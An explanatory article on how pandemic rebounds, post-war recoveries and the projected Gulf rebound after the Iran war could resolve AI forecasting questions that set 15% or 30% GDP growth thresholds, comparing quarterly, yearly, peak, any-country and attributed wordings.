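# Non-AI events that could trigger growth-threshold resolution in AI forecasting questions

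## How AI forecasting questions use growth thresholds

Forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) need an outcome that outsiders can check, and questions about the largest claims for AI often use a rate of economic growth. On forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, people estimate the chance that world output will rise by 30% in a single year, and a few people have bet money on similar figures. Such a figure is a growth threshold, and the question resolves YES if the official statistics pass it. Most people who write and read these questions want to know about AI, but the statistics measure output from every source. Wars, pandemics, oil fields and changes of accounting method can all change the statistics substantially without AI. Whether such an event could resolve a question about AI depends on the size of the change and the wording of the question.

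### Why growth became the yardstick

In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Cotra quantified this as growth ten times faster than at present, with the economy doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That would raise annual growth from just under 3% to about 32%.

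This definition is appealing because it leaves open what the AI looks like. Cotra wanted to avoid arguments over whether the technology would be one unified program or many, or whether it could have feelings, and to focus on the effect on the world that made the subject important. Cotra acknowledged that the definition's lack of concreteness was a drawback, and used more specific pictures of the technology when thinking about strategy.

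In another Open Philanthropy report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) defined explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in Gross World Product (GWP), the total output of all countries. Davidson also quoted Cotra's definition, "AI which drives Gross World Product (GWP) to grow at ~20-30% per year".

The theory behind the figure, on Davidson's account, starts with a feedback loop. For most of history, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. World growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. From about 1880, people responded to higher output by having fewer children, which broke the loop, and growth stopped accelerating. AI systems that could replace human workers, including researchers, might restore the loop, because higher output can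 pay for more AI systems even though it no longer leads to more people.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, showed that 30% growth does not require better technology once AI can replace human workers. In one of their models, growth comes only from building more AI workers and more equipment. Output grows by more than 30% a year if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the share of output that society saves and invests. They used hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs to put the cost at roughly $15,000, so a saving rate of 20% would be enough. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century. The experts in the survey that Davidson consulted were far more doubtful. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per head would average less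 than 5% a year until 2100, though they had not been asked to consider advanced AI as a possible cause of faster growth.

Growth remains the usual marker of AI's economic impact. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) modelled an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth, too little to reach a threshold of 15% or 30%.

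Some economists doubt that output is the right thing to measure. Korinek began *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report, by asking "growth in what?", since economists had defined measures such as GDP from a human-centred perspective. If those measures miss much of what AI does, AI could cause a very large change without growth crossing a threshold. That would be the opposite error to a question resolving YES without AI.

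### From a cause to a number

Because Cotra's definition says that AI "drives" the growth, a year of 30% growth with another cause would not count. Davidson's term "explosive growth" does not require AI to be the cause, and did not need to, because Davidson was studying whether AI could produce such growth.

If transformative AI is defined as AI that pushes world growth to 20% or 30%, then a century without such growth has no transformative AI. Davidson used the definition this way, reasoning that a strong economic case for growth of about 3% until 2100 would have ruled out transformative AI. A forecasting question that resolves on growth alone relies on the reverse inference, from fast growth to AI, which the definition doesn't support.

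Many questions set a growth threshold without requiring that AI cause the growth. The Manifold market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* resolves YES if inflation-adjusted gross world product in any year before 2035 exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. Its rules cover data sources and inflation in some detail but contain no condition about AI. The title of Metaculus' *What will the maximum world real GDP growth in percentage points be* (2020) doesn't specify a cause either. Its forecasters estimated 11.2% growth for the best single year of the century.

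A question can also mention AI without requiring it to cause the growth. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) requires growth of at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. Forecasters gave this a 58% chance. A related Metaculus question concerned the gap between the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and the first year in which world output is 25% above every earlier year. The central estimate was 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after. Narrower AI systems might cause growth that comes before AGI, but the date alone doesn't show whether they did.

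### The terms

The International Monetary Fund's *Measuring GDP* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Only the final sale counts, so if a miller sells flour for $4 to a baker who sells the bread for $10, GDP includes $10, not $14. Gross world product (GWP), or world GDP, is the combined GDP of all countries in a year.

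Nominal GDP values output at current prices, while real GDP adjusts for price changes. If a country produces the same output as last year but every price rises by 20%, nominal GDP grows by 20% and real GDP stays the same.

An annualised rate is one quarter's growth compounded as if it continued for four quarters. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, or BEA, which compiles the American national accounts, publishes most of its quarterly growth figures in this form so that readers can compare them with yearly ones. The formula is

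annualised rate = ((this quarter's level ÷ last quarter's level)⁴ − 1) × 100.

In BEA's worked example, real GDP rises from $10,493.1 billion to $10,597.1 billion, an increase of 1.0% in the quarter, or 4.0% at an annual rate. Annualizing roughly quadruples a small quarterly change, whether or not the change lasts. BEA leaves some volatile series, such as corporate profits, at quarterly rates because annual rates may mislead.

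Peak-relative growth compares output with its highest earlier level rather than with the previous period. Suppose output falls from 100 to 75 in a war and returns to 100 the next year. Growth on the previous year is 33%, but peak-relative growth is zero. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as real GWP above 130% of its maximum in all previous years, to exclude a crash followed by a quick recovery. They also count only figures that statistical agencies produce under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies, which gives some protection against poor data.

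Resolution criteria are the written rules for settling a question or bet. In the Manifold market's example, if the highest GWP up to the end of 2025 is $100 trillion, GWP in 2026 must exceed $130 trillion. The resolver is the person or body that applies the criteria, often with some discretion. The market's creator, for example, reserved the right to exclude sources with unreliable figures.

A false positive is a YES resolution caused by something other than AI-driven growth. The wartime economy above would produce one for any question about 30% growth on the previous year. The possibility of false positives distorts forecasts before any occur. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI will push growth past a threshold and a separate 5% chance that only something else will. If the question doesn't specify a cause, the correct forecast is 15%, and anyone who reads it as the probability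 of transformative AI overstates that probability by half.

### How far away 15% and 30% are

Output per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Davidson. Recent figures are close to that. ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) reported the IMF's October estimates that the advanced economies grew by 2.0% in 2025 and would grow by 2.1% in 2026 and 1.9% in 2027. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025 and was expected to grow by 3.1% in 2026. India, the fastest-growing large economy, was expected to grow by 7%.

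World growth of 15% would be nearly five times the 2026 rate, and 30% nearly ten times. An economy of size 100 that grows by 3% a year reaches 134 after ten years. It reaches 405 at 15% and 1,379 at 30%.

A single growth rate can also combine opposing causes. The IMF judged that the AI boom was offsetting damage from sharply higher oil and gas prices during the Iran war, so the 2026 figure of 3.1% reflects both.

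A local event can push one country over a growth threshold much more easily than it can push the world over. The IMF calculates world real growth as an average of countries' growth rates, weighted by their shares of total output. If one economy makes up a quarter of the world's output and all the others grow by 3%, that economy would have to grow by 51% in a year to bring world growth to 15%, and by 111% to bring it to 30%. A small country could double its output and barely change the world figure, but that growth would easily settle a question about whether any single country crosses the threshold.

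### Five test wordings

Actual questions vary in many ways, but five wordings cover most of the differences that matter for false positives. X is the threshold in percent.

| Wording | Resolves YES if | What that takes at X = 15 | What that takes at X = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | real GDP in some quarter grows at an annualised rate above X% | a rise of more than 3.6% on the previous quarter | a rise of more than 6.8% on the previous quarter |
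| Yearly | real GDP in some year is more than X% above the previous year | from 100 last year to above 115 | from 100 last year to above 130 |
| Peak | real GDP in some year is more than X% above the highest earlier year | above 115, if the best earlier year was 100 | above 130, if the best earlier year was 100 |
| Any-country | at least one country passes the yearly test | one country going from 100 to above 115 | one country going from 100 to above 130 |
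| Attributed | at least one country passes the yearly test because of AI | the same, with AI as the cause | the same, with AI as the cause |

The quarterly, yearly and peak wordings can apply to the world economy or to a single country's. The 30% threshold comes from Davidson, and the 15% threshold comes from *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which sets out the terms of a wager on American growth between the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and others. The attributed wording is based on the forecaster Matthew Barnett's market about single countries. Each event below is tested against all five wordings, at X = 15 and at X = 30.

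For the same economy and threshold, the peak wording is stricter than the yearly wording, and the yearly wording is stricter than the quarterly one. Output that is 15% above its highest earlier year must also be at least 15% above the previous year. If a year's output is more than 15% above the previous year's, at least one quarter in those two years must have grown at an annualised rate of more than 15%. But one exceptional quarter can pass the quarterly test even if the year's growth does not exceed 15%.

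The wordings differ most after a fall in output, because regaining lost output takes a larger percentage rise than the percentage fall. An economy that loses 13% of its output and regains all of it the next year grows by about 15% that year, and one that loses and regains 23% grows by about 30%. Smaller losses are enough under the quarterly wording. A fall of about 3.4% in one quarter, regained in the next, produces an annualised growth rate of 15%, and a fall of about 6.3% produces 30%. Under the peak wording, a recovery to the previous peak does not count as growth, however deep the fall was.

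The any-country wording is loose because it covers so many growth figures. The IMF has 191 member countries, so a question open for ten years covers about 1,900 annual figures, many of them from small economies where one industry or one war can dominate the total. The attributed wording covers the same figures but counts only growth caused by AI, so it should exclude every false positive, provided the resolver can establish what caused the growth.

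## The pandemic rebound of 2020 and 2021

The US recovery from the first COVID-19 lockdowns would have resolved at least one growth question YES if the question's wording had not changed beforehand. Metaculus' *Will the US set a new annual GDP growth rate record high*, which covers the years before 2030, originally required real GDP to grow by more than 13.4% at an annualised quarterly rate. An edit on 22 February 2019 replaced this with growth of more than 8.7% over the preceding year, the rate the US reached in 1950. Manifold's market of the same name, which reproduces the criteria and resolves with the original, includes a note of the edit.

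Twenty months after the edit, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Advance Estimate)* (2020) put growth in that quarter at an annualised 33.1%, about two and a half times the original threshold. Under the original wording, the question would have resolved YES more than nine years early. No calendar year since the edit has passed 8.7%. The criteria don't mention AI, but an AI boom is one of the more obvious ways to beat a post-war record set in 1950, so readers could easily treat forecasts on the question as forecasts about AI.

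### From quarterly levels to 33.1%

*Real Gross Domestic Product*, from FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the quarterly levels as they stood in December 2020. They are in billions of 2012 dollars at annual rates, so each is roughly four times what the economy produced in the quarter. The percentages are calculated from these levels.

| Quarter | Real GDP | Change on previous quarter | Annualised rate |
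|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2019 | 19,254.0 | +0.6% | +2.4% |
| First quarter of 2020 | 19,010.8 | −1.3% | −5.0% |
| Second quarter of 2020 | 17,302.5 | −9.0% | −31.4% |
| Third quarter of 2020 | 18,583.5 | +7.4% | +33.1% |

Output fell 9.0% between the first and second quarters, from 19,010.8 to 17,302.5 (a ratio of 0.9101). Compounded over four quarters, that is an annualised fall of 31.4% (0.9101⁴ = 0.686).

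The same calculation applies to the rise. Third-quarter output was 18,583.5 ÷ 17,302.5 = 1.0740 times second-quarter output, and 1.0740⁴ = 1.331, so a quarterly rise of 7.4% becomes an annualized rise of 33.1%.

Third-quarter output was still $670 billion, or 3.5%, below its level at the end of 2019, even though it rose at an annualised rate of 33.1% after falling at 31.4% the quarter before. The rise started from a much lower base, and output had already slipped in the first quarter. The economy had lost $1,951 billion over two quarters and regained about two-thirds of that, $1,281 billion. Just to return to the earlier peak in that one quarter, output would have had to rise 11.3%, or 53% annualised.

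The annualised rate was also a poor guide to growth over the following year. According to current figures in Equibles' *Real Gross Domestic Product (GDPC1)*, a copy of the FRED series, output rose by only 1.1% in the fourth quarter of 2020. It rose by 12.4% over the four quarters to the second quarter of 2021, and well over half of that rise came in the third quarter of 2020.

People drew very different conclusions from the same release. The White House's *The Great American Recovery* (2020) presented the quarter as the largest on record and credited President Trump's policies, while noting that a third of the lost output was still missing. Gregory Daco, the chief US economist at the consultancy Oxford Economics, called the figure "record-breaking and meaningless at the same time", as The Week's *Record-breaking GDP growth leaves U.S. economy in the same place* (2020) reported. Record-breaking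 growth is still enough to resolve a question with a quarterly threshold. In July, the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic projections for Congress, had projected annualised growth of 17.0% for the quarter. Even that rebound, though much weaker than the actual one, would have passed 13.4%.

### Revisions and a second measure of output

The Bureau's second estimate left the 33.1% unchanged, and its third, *Gross Domestic Product (Third Estimate), Corporate Profits (Revised), and GDP by Industry* (2020), raised it to 33.4%. Later revisions raised it to the current 34.9% and reduced the second-quarter fall from 31.4% to 28.0%. The revised rates are the highest and lowest since 1947 in DBnomics' copy of the official *Table 1.2.1. Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product*. The Bureau opened only the figures from 2021 onwards to revision in its 2026 update,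 so the 2020 rates stand for now.

None of these revisions affects a threshold of 13.4%, 15% or 30%, but the choice of measure could have changed the result at 30%. Few people would think to specify the measure when writing a question about explosive growth. Besides GDP, the Bureau estimates gross domestic income (GDI), the total of incomes earned and costs incurred in producing GDP. The two are equal in principle, but the Bureau builds them from largely independent data. The Bureau's *Gross Domestic Product, Third Quarter 2020 (Second Estimate)* (2020) gives annualised third-quarter growth of 25.5% for real GDI and 29.2% for the average of real GDP and real GDI. A question with a 30% threshold for annualised quarterly growth would have resolved YES on GDP and NO on GDI or the average.

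An annualized rate also depends on the length of the period it covers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) reports that GDP fell at an annual rate of 17.4% over the whole contraction, from the end of 2019 to the second quarter of 2020. The 28.0% rate describes the same slump but covers only one quarter. Over the two quarters, GDP actually fell by about 9.1%, since √0.826 = 0.909.

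The revised data also put third-quarter output about 2% below its level at the end of 2019, instead of 3.5%. Output passed that level in the first quarter of 2021.

### Why the original threshold was 13.4%

The 13.4% probably came from the wrong series. The data site Trading Economics lists 13.4%, in the fourth quarter of 1950, as the record for growth on the same quarter a year earlier. The pre-pandemic record for annualised quarterly growth was 16.7%, in the first quarter of 1950, according to the White House. If the question's writer applied the year-on-year record to annualised growth, an annualised rate of 14% would have resolved a question about a new record even though it was below the existing one.

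Using the year-on-year series consistently would have avoided that mistake, but the rebound would still have come close to triggering resolution. The quarterly version of FRED's *National Accounts* series, which comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), shows growth on the same quarter a year earlier. This was 12.4% in the second quarter of 2021, one percentage point short of the 1950 record, because the comparison was with the lowest point of the slump, when businesses across the country were shut. In the third quarter of 2020, when annualised growth was at its highest, output was still 1.4% lower than a year before.

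### Growth over calendar years

The swing was much smaller over whole years. American real GDP fell by 2.1% in 2020 and grew by 6.2% in 2021, on the annual version of the same series. The 2020 average fell much less than output did at the low point because it includes a mostly normal first quarter and two quarters of partial recovery. Annual growth in 2021 was therefore measured from a higher base than the low point.

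Growth of 6.2% in 2021 was the fastest since 1984, but much of it was recovery from 2020. Output fell 2.08% in 2020 and rose 6.15% in 2021, which left it 3.9% above its previous peak in 2019 (0.9792 × 1.0615 = 1.039). Two ordinary years of 2% growth would have produced about the same increase.

The pandemic rebound therefore did not trigger the edited question, but a rebound from a deeper slump could. If output had fallen by 4.5% in 2020 instead of 2.1%, and had still reached the same level in 2021, growth in 2021 would have been 8.8%. That would have been a new record by the question's definition, though the country would have been no better off. A fall of that size was plausible. The first official estimate for 2020 was a fall of 3.5%, which the Bureau had revised to 3.4% by the time Mutikani's *US economy contracted at average of 19.2% during pandemic recession* (2021) was published.

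In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave the edited question a 20% chance of resolving YES. A companion question, Metaculus' *What will be the highest level of annual GDP growth* (2020), covers the US before 2030 and opened in July 2020, in time to include the rebound. By March 2025 its median forecast was 6.1%, almost exactly the growth rate in 2021. That median mostly reflects the judgement that the remaining years had about an even chance of beating the pandemic recovery, so it would be a mistake to read it as an estimate of AI's effect on the US economy.

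The high end of the same forecast is more informative about AI. Forecasters gave a 4.3% chance of a year with growth above 30%. A rebound alone could produce that only if the US first lost about 23% of its output in a year, roughly eleven times the fall in 2020. Most of that 4.3% presumably reflects beliefs about AI or another new source of growth.

### Larger swings elsewhere

Other economies fell further than the American one. British output, for example, fell by about a fifth in the second quarter of 2020 and rose by about 17% in the third. The UK's statistical office doesn't annualise its headline quarterly figures, but annualised with the American formula, that rise would be about 87%. Over calendar years, British output fell by about 10% in 2020 and grew by between 8% and 9% in 2021. The 2021 growth was well short of 15% and left output below its 2019 level.

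The Maldives' economy grew by well over 30% in the full calendar year 2021. It depends on foreign tourists, and output had fallen by about a third in 2020, when the government closed the borders for several months. Output partly recovered as visitors returned, but it was still below its 2019 level, because after a fall of a third, even 40% growth brings an economy back to only about 94% of its original size.

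This matters for any question that counts every country, because tourism economies are exactly where a travel ban does the most damage.

### The world

Global figures average the deepest slumps and strongest recoveries with milder ones. World real output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% in 2021, which left it a little under 3% above its 2019 level (0.97 × 1.06 = 1.028).

One commenter on the Manifold market *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%* thought the threshold preposterous, saying that the largest annual increase in decades was 9%, from 2020 to 2021. Another replied that the market measures growth from an earlier peak, and that growth in 2021 was only 2.6% by this standard. The 9% figure is too high for real growth. If it were right, and output in 2021 was 2.6% above 2019, world output would have had to fall by almost 6% in 2020, about twice the actual fall.

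The 2.6% figure is about right but not reliable to a decimal place. A fall of 3.1% followed by growth of 5.9% gives 2.6%, while a fall of 2.7% followed by growth of 6.5% gives 3.6%. Estimates of world growth can easily differ by that much because of revisions, or because one institution weights countries at market exchange rates and another at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. The difference is irrelevant to a 30% threshold, and the commenter's main point holds, since peak-relative growth of 2.6% is less than half of that year's ordinary growth of 5.9%.

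The world was also far from a false positive by the ordinary measure. Output fell in 2020 by less than a quarter of the 13% that a 15% rebound requires, even though the pandemic closed businesses in most countries within a few weeks of each other.

### The five wordings

| Wording | X = 15 | X = 30 | Deciding figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | YES | YES | United States, third quarter of 2020: 34.9% annualised |
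| Yearly | NO for the US and the world | NO for the US and the world | 2021: US 6.2%, world about 6% |
| Peak | NO | NO | 2021 against 2019: US +3.9%, world about +3%, UK and Maldives below |
| Any-country | YES | YES | Maldives in 2021: well over 30% |
| Attributed | NO | NO | AI did not cause the recoveries |

The clearest false positive comes from the quarterly wording, because one American quarter in 2020 passed both thresholds while output was still below its earlier peak. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put annualised growth at 3.4%, about a tenth of the 2020 figure, in a year when AI was already lifting growth. A 15% quarterly threshold would have given a false positive even without a pandemic, because growth reached 16.7% in early 1950.

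Under the yearly wording, the result depends on which economy the question covers. The US and the world stay well below 15%, but a question about the Maldives alone would resolve YES at a 30% threshold, and under the any-country wording that one result would be enough to resolve the whole question YES. The peak wording excludes the Maldives, the American quarter and the world rebound without requiring a judgement about their causes. The 2026 bet on American growth also has a clause excluding rebounds.

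The attributed wording also gives the right answer easily here, since nobody could plausibly credit AI with the reopening of restaurants and car dealers in 2020. The resolver didn't need to know the pandemic's full effect on third-quarter GDP, which the Bureau said it could not quantify because it could not separate the effect from the rest of its source data. In a year that combined a rebound with an AI boom, the resolver would need to know how much each had contributed.

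## Recovery from war and economic collapse

Libya's economy more than doubled in 2012 but was still about a fifth smaller than in 2010. The country depends on oil, and the civil war that overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 almost stopped production. Crude output fell from an average of 1.77 million barrels a day in 2010 to 22,000 in July 2011, according to the IMF report summarised in pan.am's *IMF* (2012).

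The IMF's *Public Information Notice* (2013) gives growth rates for the whole economy and for its oil and non-oil parts. The levels in this table follow from those rates, with 2010 set to 100.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Growth in 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 100 | 38 | 78 | +104.5% |
| Oil and gas | 100 | 28 | 87 | +211.4% |
| Everything else | 100 | 48 | 68 | +43.7% |

Real GDP fell by 62.1% in 2011 and grew by 104.5% in 2012, which left output at 77.5% of its pre-war level (0.379 × 2.045 = 0.775). The growth rates also imply that oil and gas made up about half of real output before the war and nearly three-quarters of the rise in 2012.

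Libya Business News' *IMF sees Libya economic growth doubling this year* (2012) described such rebounds as not unusual after a conflict, when rebuilding projects boost the economy. In Libya, however, rebuilding had barely begun. Government capital spending was 5.3% of GDP in 2012, down from 25.6% in 2010. Most of the growth came from restarting existing wells, which is much quicker than building anything new.

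Libya's real output in 2012 was still below its 2010 level, but nominal figures would not have shown this. At current prices, output was $74.8 billion in 2010 and $81.9 billion in 2012.

In May 2013 the IMF expected Libya's economy to grow by another 20.2% that year. That would have passed a 15% threshold for the second year running, with output still 7% below its 2010 level. Instead, armed groups blockaded the oil ports from that summer, and output fell again.

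Libya's recovery was too small to affect a question about world growth. Its output in 2011 was about 0.05% of the world total, so doubling it added roughly 0.05 percentage points to world growth.

### Other recoveries

Libya's growth rate was extreme but not unique. The figures below are approximate.

| Economy | Year | Real growth | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1993 | 34% | Iraq's invasion in 1990 and the oil-well fires of 1991 |
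| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 1996 | 89% | the war of 1992–1995 |
| Iraq | 2004 | 53% | the American-led invasion of 2003 |

Iraq's output had fallen by more than a third in 2003, so growth of 53% only brought it back to roughly its 2002 level. Bosnia had lost most of its economy, and even after growing by 89% it was far poorer than before the war.

These cases, along with Libya in 2012 and the Maldives in 2021, show how weak the any-country wording is. Every ten-year period since 1990 includes at least one of these five years, so a question about whether any country would grow by more than 30% within ten years would have resolved YES whenever it opened, without any contribution from AI.

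Japan after 1945 is different because its growth continued long after the recovery was complete. Output roughly halved in 1945 and did not pass its wartime peak until about 1953. It then grew by nearly 10% a year for two decades, and by 1973 it was more than five times the wartime peak. Growth in the best years of that period reached only about 13%, which would have crossed a 10% threshold but not a 15% one.

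### How deep the fall has to be

Suppose output starts at 1 and falls by a share L, leaving 1 − L. Returning to 1 takes growth g, where (1 − L)(1 + g) = 1, so

g = L ÷ (1 − L).

Solving the formula for the loss gives L = g ÷ (1 + g), where g is the growth from a full rebound. A full rebound of 15% therefore requires a prior loss of 13%, and one of 30% requires a loss of 23%.

A country that regains only part of its loss grows by that fraction of g, the growth needed for a full recovery. Libya would have needed growth of 164% to return to its 2010 level in one year. It regained 64% of its loss, which implies growth of about 105% (64% of 164%). This matches the IMF's figure apart from rounding.

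A slower recovery needs a much deeper fall to produce the same annual growth, because the rebound is spread over more years.

| Time taken to regain the old level | Loss needed for 15% a year | Loss needed for 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 13% | 23% |
| Two years | 24% | 41% |
| Four years | 43% | 65% |

For the world as a whole, even the one-year losses are far outside recent experience. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) reports that world output fell by 2.7% in 2020. A 30% rebound to the previous level would require a fall of about 23%, more than eight times as deep. The IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2025) projected world output in 2025 at about $117 trillion at market exchange rates, and 23% of that is almost the entire annual output of the United States.

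The Great Depression came closer. Estimates put the fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 at around 15%, so returning to the 1929 level required growth of almost 18%. But that growth was spread over several years. World output may also have fallen sharply in 1945 and 1946, when Germany and Japan were in ruins and the United States was closing its arms factories. Annual estimates for those years are patchy, but the recovery was again too gradual to produce a year of 15% growth.

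The formula gives the growth that a complete recovery would require, but a recovery that fast may not be possible. Libya's oil fields and the Maldives' hotels were mostly intact when production or tourism stopped, so output could return within months. Japan had to rebuild its cities and factories, and its recovery took about eight years. A nuclear war might easily destroy 23% of world output, but it would also destroy much of what a one-year recovery would need. A false positive for world growth would more plausibly come from an interruption that stops production almost everywhere but leaves people and equipment unharmed. The 2020 lockdowns were an interruption of this kind, but they reduced world output by far less than 23%.

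### The Gulf in 2026 and 2027

The Iran war has created the conditions for the next test of the any-country wording. About a fifth of the world's oil supply normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war nearly stopped that traffic. Attacks and precautionary shutdowns cut the region's oil production by more than 10 million barrels a day, according to an early IMF estimate.

EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026) gives the projections from the IMF's October *World Economic Outlook*. The last two columns apply the formula to them.

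| Economy | 2026 | 2027 | Growth needed to regain the 2025 level | Level in 2027 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | −16.0% | +19.0% | 19.0% | 100.0 |
| Qatar | −15.6% | +18.8% | 18.5% | 100.3 |
| Kuwait | −16.7% | +17.1% | 20.0% | 97.5 |
| Bahrain | −11.3% | +13.9% | 12.7% | 101.0 |

If these projections are right, three of the four countries will grow by more than 15% in 2027, but none of the four will be more than about 1% richer than in 2025. A question asking whether any country will grow by more than 15% in a year would then resolve YES because a shipping lane had reopened to tankers. None of the four is expected to come near 30% growth.

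The projections depend heavily on when the strait reopens. The IMF's baseline assumes that reopening begins in March 2027 and that conditions approach pre-war levels by October. An earlier recovery in traffic partly reversed. *Oman economy to grow 4.1% as Gulf faces contraction* (Gulam, 2026) reported that the strait was largely closed to Gulf oil exports until the end of August, and that exports then averaged 88% of their pre-war level in September. By the end of that month, they had dropped from an average of 16.7 million barrels a day to 13.4 million. A later reopening would move part of the rebound into 2028, which could keep growth below 15% in both years. If there is no recovery in 2027, the rebound could instead be concentrated in 2028.

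Qatar is the closest case. In November the IMF reduced its estimate of Qatar's 2026 contraction to 14.5%, as reported in Arab News' *IMF raises Qatar's 2026 GDP forecast, sees 14.5% contraction* (2026). A full recovery would now take growth of 17.0%, down from 18.5% under the earlier estimate. The rating agency S&P expects a fall of 14% and then growth of 15%, according to EconoTimes' *The National Reports S&P Expects Qatar GDP to Fall 14% in 2026* (2026). That growth forecast is exactly at the threshold, so a difference of a tenth of a percentage point could determine whether Qatar passes it.

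Forecasters had little warning. In April the IMF still expected output to fall by only 0.6% in Kuwait and 6.8% in Iraq. It projected the deepest fall of the four countries, 8.6%, for Qatar, which would have needed growth of just 9.4% to recover. Within six months, a likely false positive had appeared that the official projections had not shown.

The four economies together produce less than 1% of world output, so neither their losses nor their rebounds will move the world figure much.

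### Questions about doubling

Some questions about AI use a doubling of world output instead of an annual growth rate. The best known are based on AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition of "slow takeoff," which is quoted by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative, and people disagree about whether it would take days or years. Under Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. An eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling.

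A four-year doubling takes growth of 18.9% a year (2^(1/4) = 1.189), compared with 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI would have weaker predecessors. AI capable of producing 50% growth would probably arrive years before AI capable of producing 100%, so the slower doubling would appear first in the statistics.

The order of the doublings means little unless the longer one has to finish first. If output doubles in one year and does not fall, it has also doubled over any four-year interval that contains that year. For past doublings, AI Impacts therefore checked whether the longer one was complete before the shorter one began.

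Metaculus has turned the definition into several questions. In *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (Metaculus, 2018), forecasters gave a 57% chance that the four-year doubling comes first. In *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (Metaculus, 2022), they gave a 61% chance that an eight-year doubling finishes before a two-year one. *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* (WilliamKiely, 2020) asks only whether a four-year doubling will happen before 2050, and the forecast is 43%.

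Taken at face value, the 57% and the 43% conflict. Both questions are due to resolve at the start of 2050, and a four-year doubling can't come first unless it happens, so the first probability should be no higher than the second. Different people made the two forecasts, which may explain some of the gap. Many of those who gave 57% may also have assumed that some rapid doubling will occur and estimated only which kind would come first. If so, a reader who takes the 57% as the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050 will overestimate that chance.

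Neither Christiano's definition nor the titles of these questions require output to pass its earlier peak. If the world lost half its output and regained it over the next four years, output would double, at 18.9% a year, even though the world would be no richer than before the loss.

A somewhat smaller loss would be enough if the world also caught up with the growth it had missed. Suppose output is 100 before the disaster, falls 42% to 58 the next year, and four years later reaches the level it would have had with uninterrupted 3% annual growth. It would then be 116, twice its lowest level.

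For Christiano's test, a rebound would be worse than an ordinary false positive, because the test depends on which doubling comes first. A rebound in the 2030s would settle the question in favour of slow takeoff, even if AI later doubled world output in a single year with no warning. A rebound can also be mistaken for a fast takeoff. A version of the test for Libya starting in 2008 would have made this error in 2012, since output doubled that year and had not grown by more than 5% in any of the three years before the war.

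A resolver who put Christiano's purpose above the literal wording would probably discount a rebound, but a question shouldn't depend on the resolver doing so. Metaculus uses safer wording in a question about the first year in which world real GDP exceeds 130% of its highest earlier level. The median forecast is 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123. A doubling question with similar wording would require output to be at least twice its highest level up to the start of the four years.

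The literal reading has little effect on the 43%. A halving of world output would be more than 18 times as deep as the fall in 2020, and the world would then have to recover twice as fast as Japan did. Still, the economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, took the possibility seriously enough to count a halving of output in their bet.

A moderate disaster followed by fast growth is more plausible. Suppose world output fell by 20% in one year and then rose, over four years, to 60% above its old peak. Output would have doubled from its lowest point (1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2), but growth from the old peak would average only 9.9% a year over the five years. Even if AI caused most of that growth, resolving the question on the doubling would overstate how fast the economy had grown beyond its old peak.

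Doubling questions can also mislead without a disaster. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that AI could improve gradually while remaining a small part of the economy, so that output accelerates only when the technology is close to transformative. The statistics would then show a fast takeoff despite the gradual progress.

### The five wordings after a war

| Wording | X = 15 | X = 30 | Deciding figures |
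|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | YES for Libya | YES for Libya | growth of 104.5% in 2012 implies at least one quarter above both thresholds |
| Yearly | YES for Libya, Kuwait, Bosnia and Iraq; NO for the world | the same | national growth of 34% to 104.5%; no world rebound near 15% |
| Peak | NO for Libya | NO for Libya | output in 2012 was 22% below 2010 |
| Any-country | YES | YES | any one of the four countries is enough |
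| Attributed | NO | NO | the growth came from peace and restored production |

The projected Gulf rebounds would add YES results at the 15% threshold under the yearly and any-country wordings, but none at 30%. Under the peak wording, Bahrain is the highest of the four, at about 1%.

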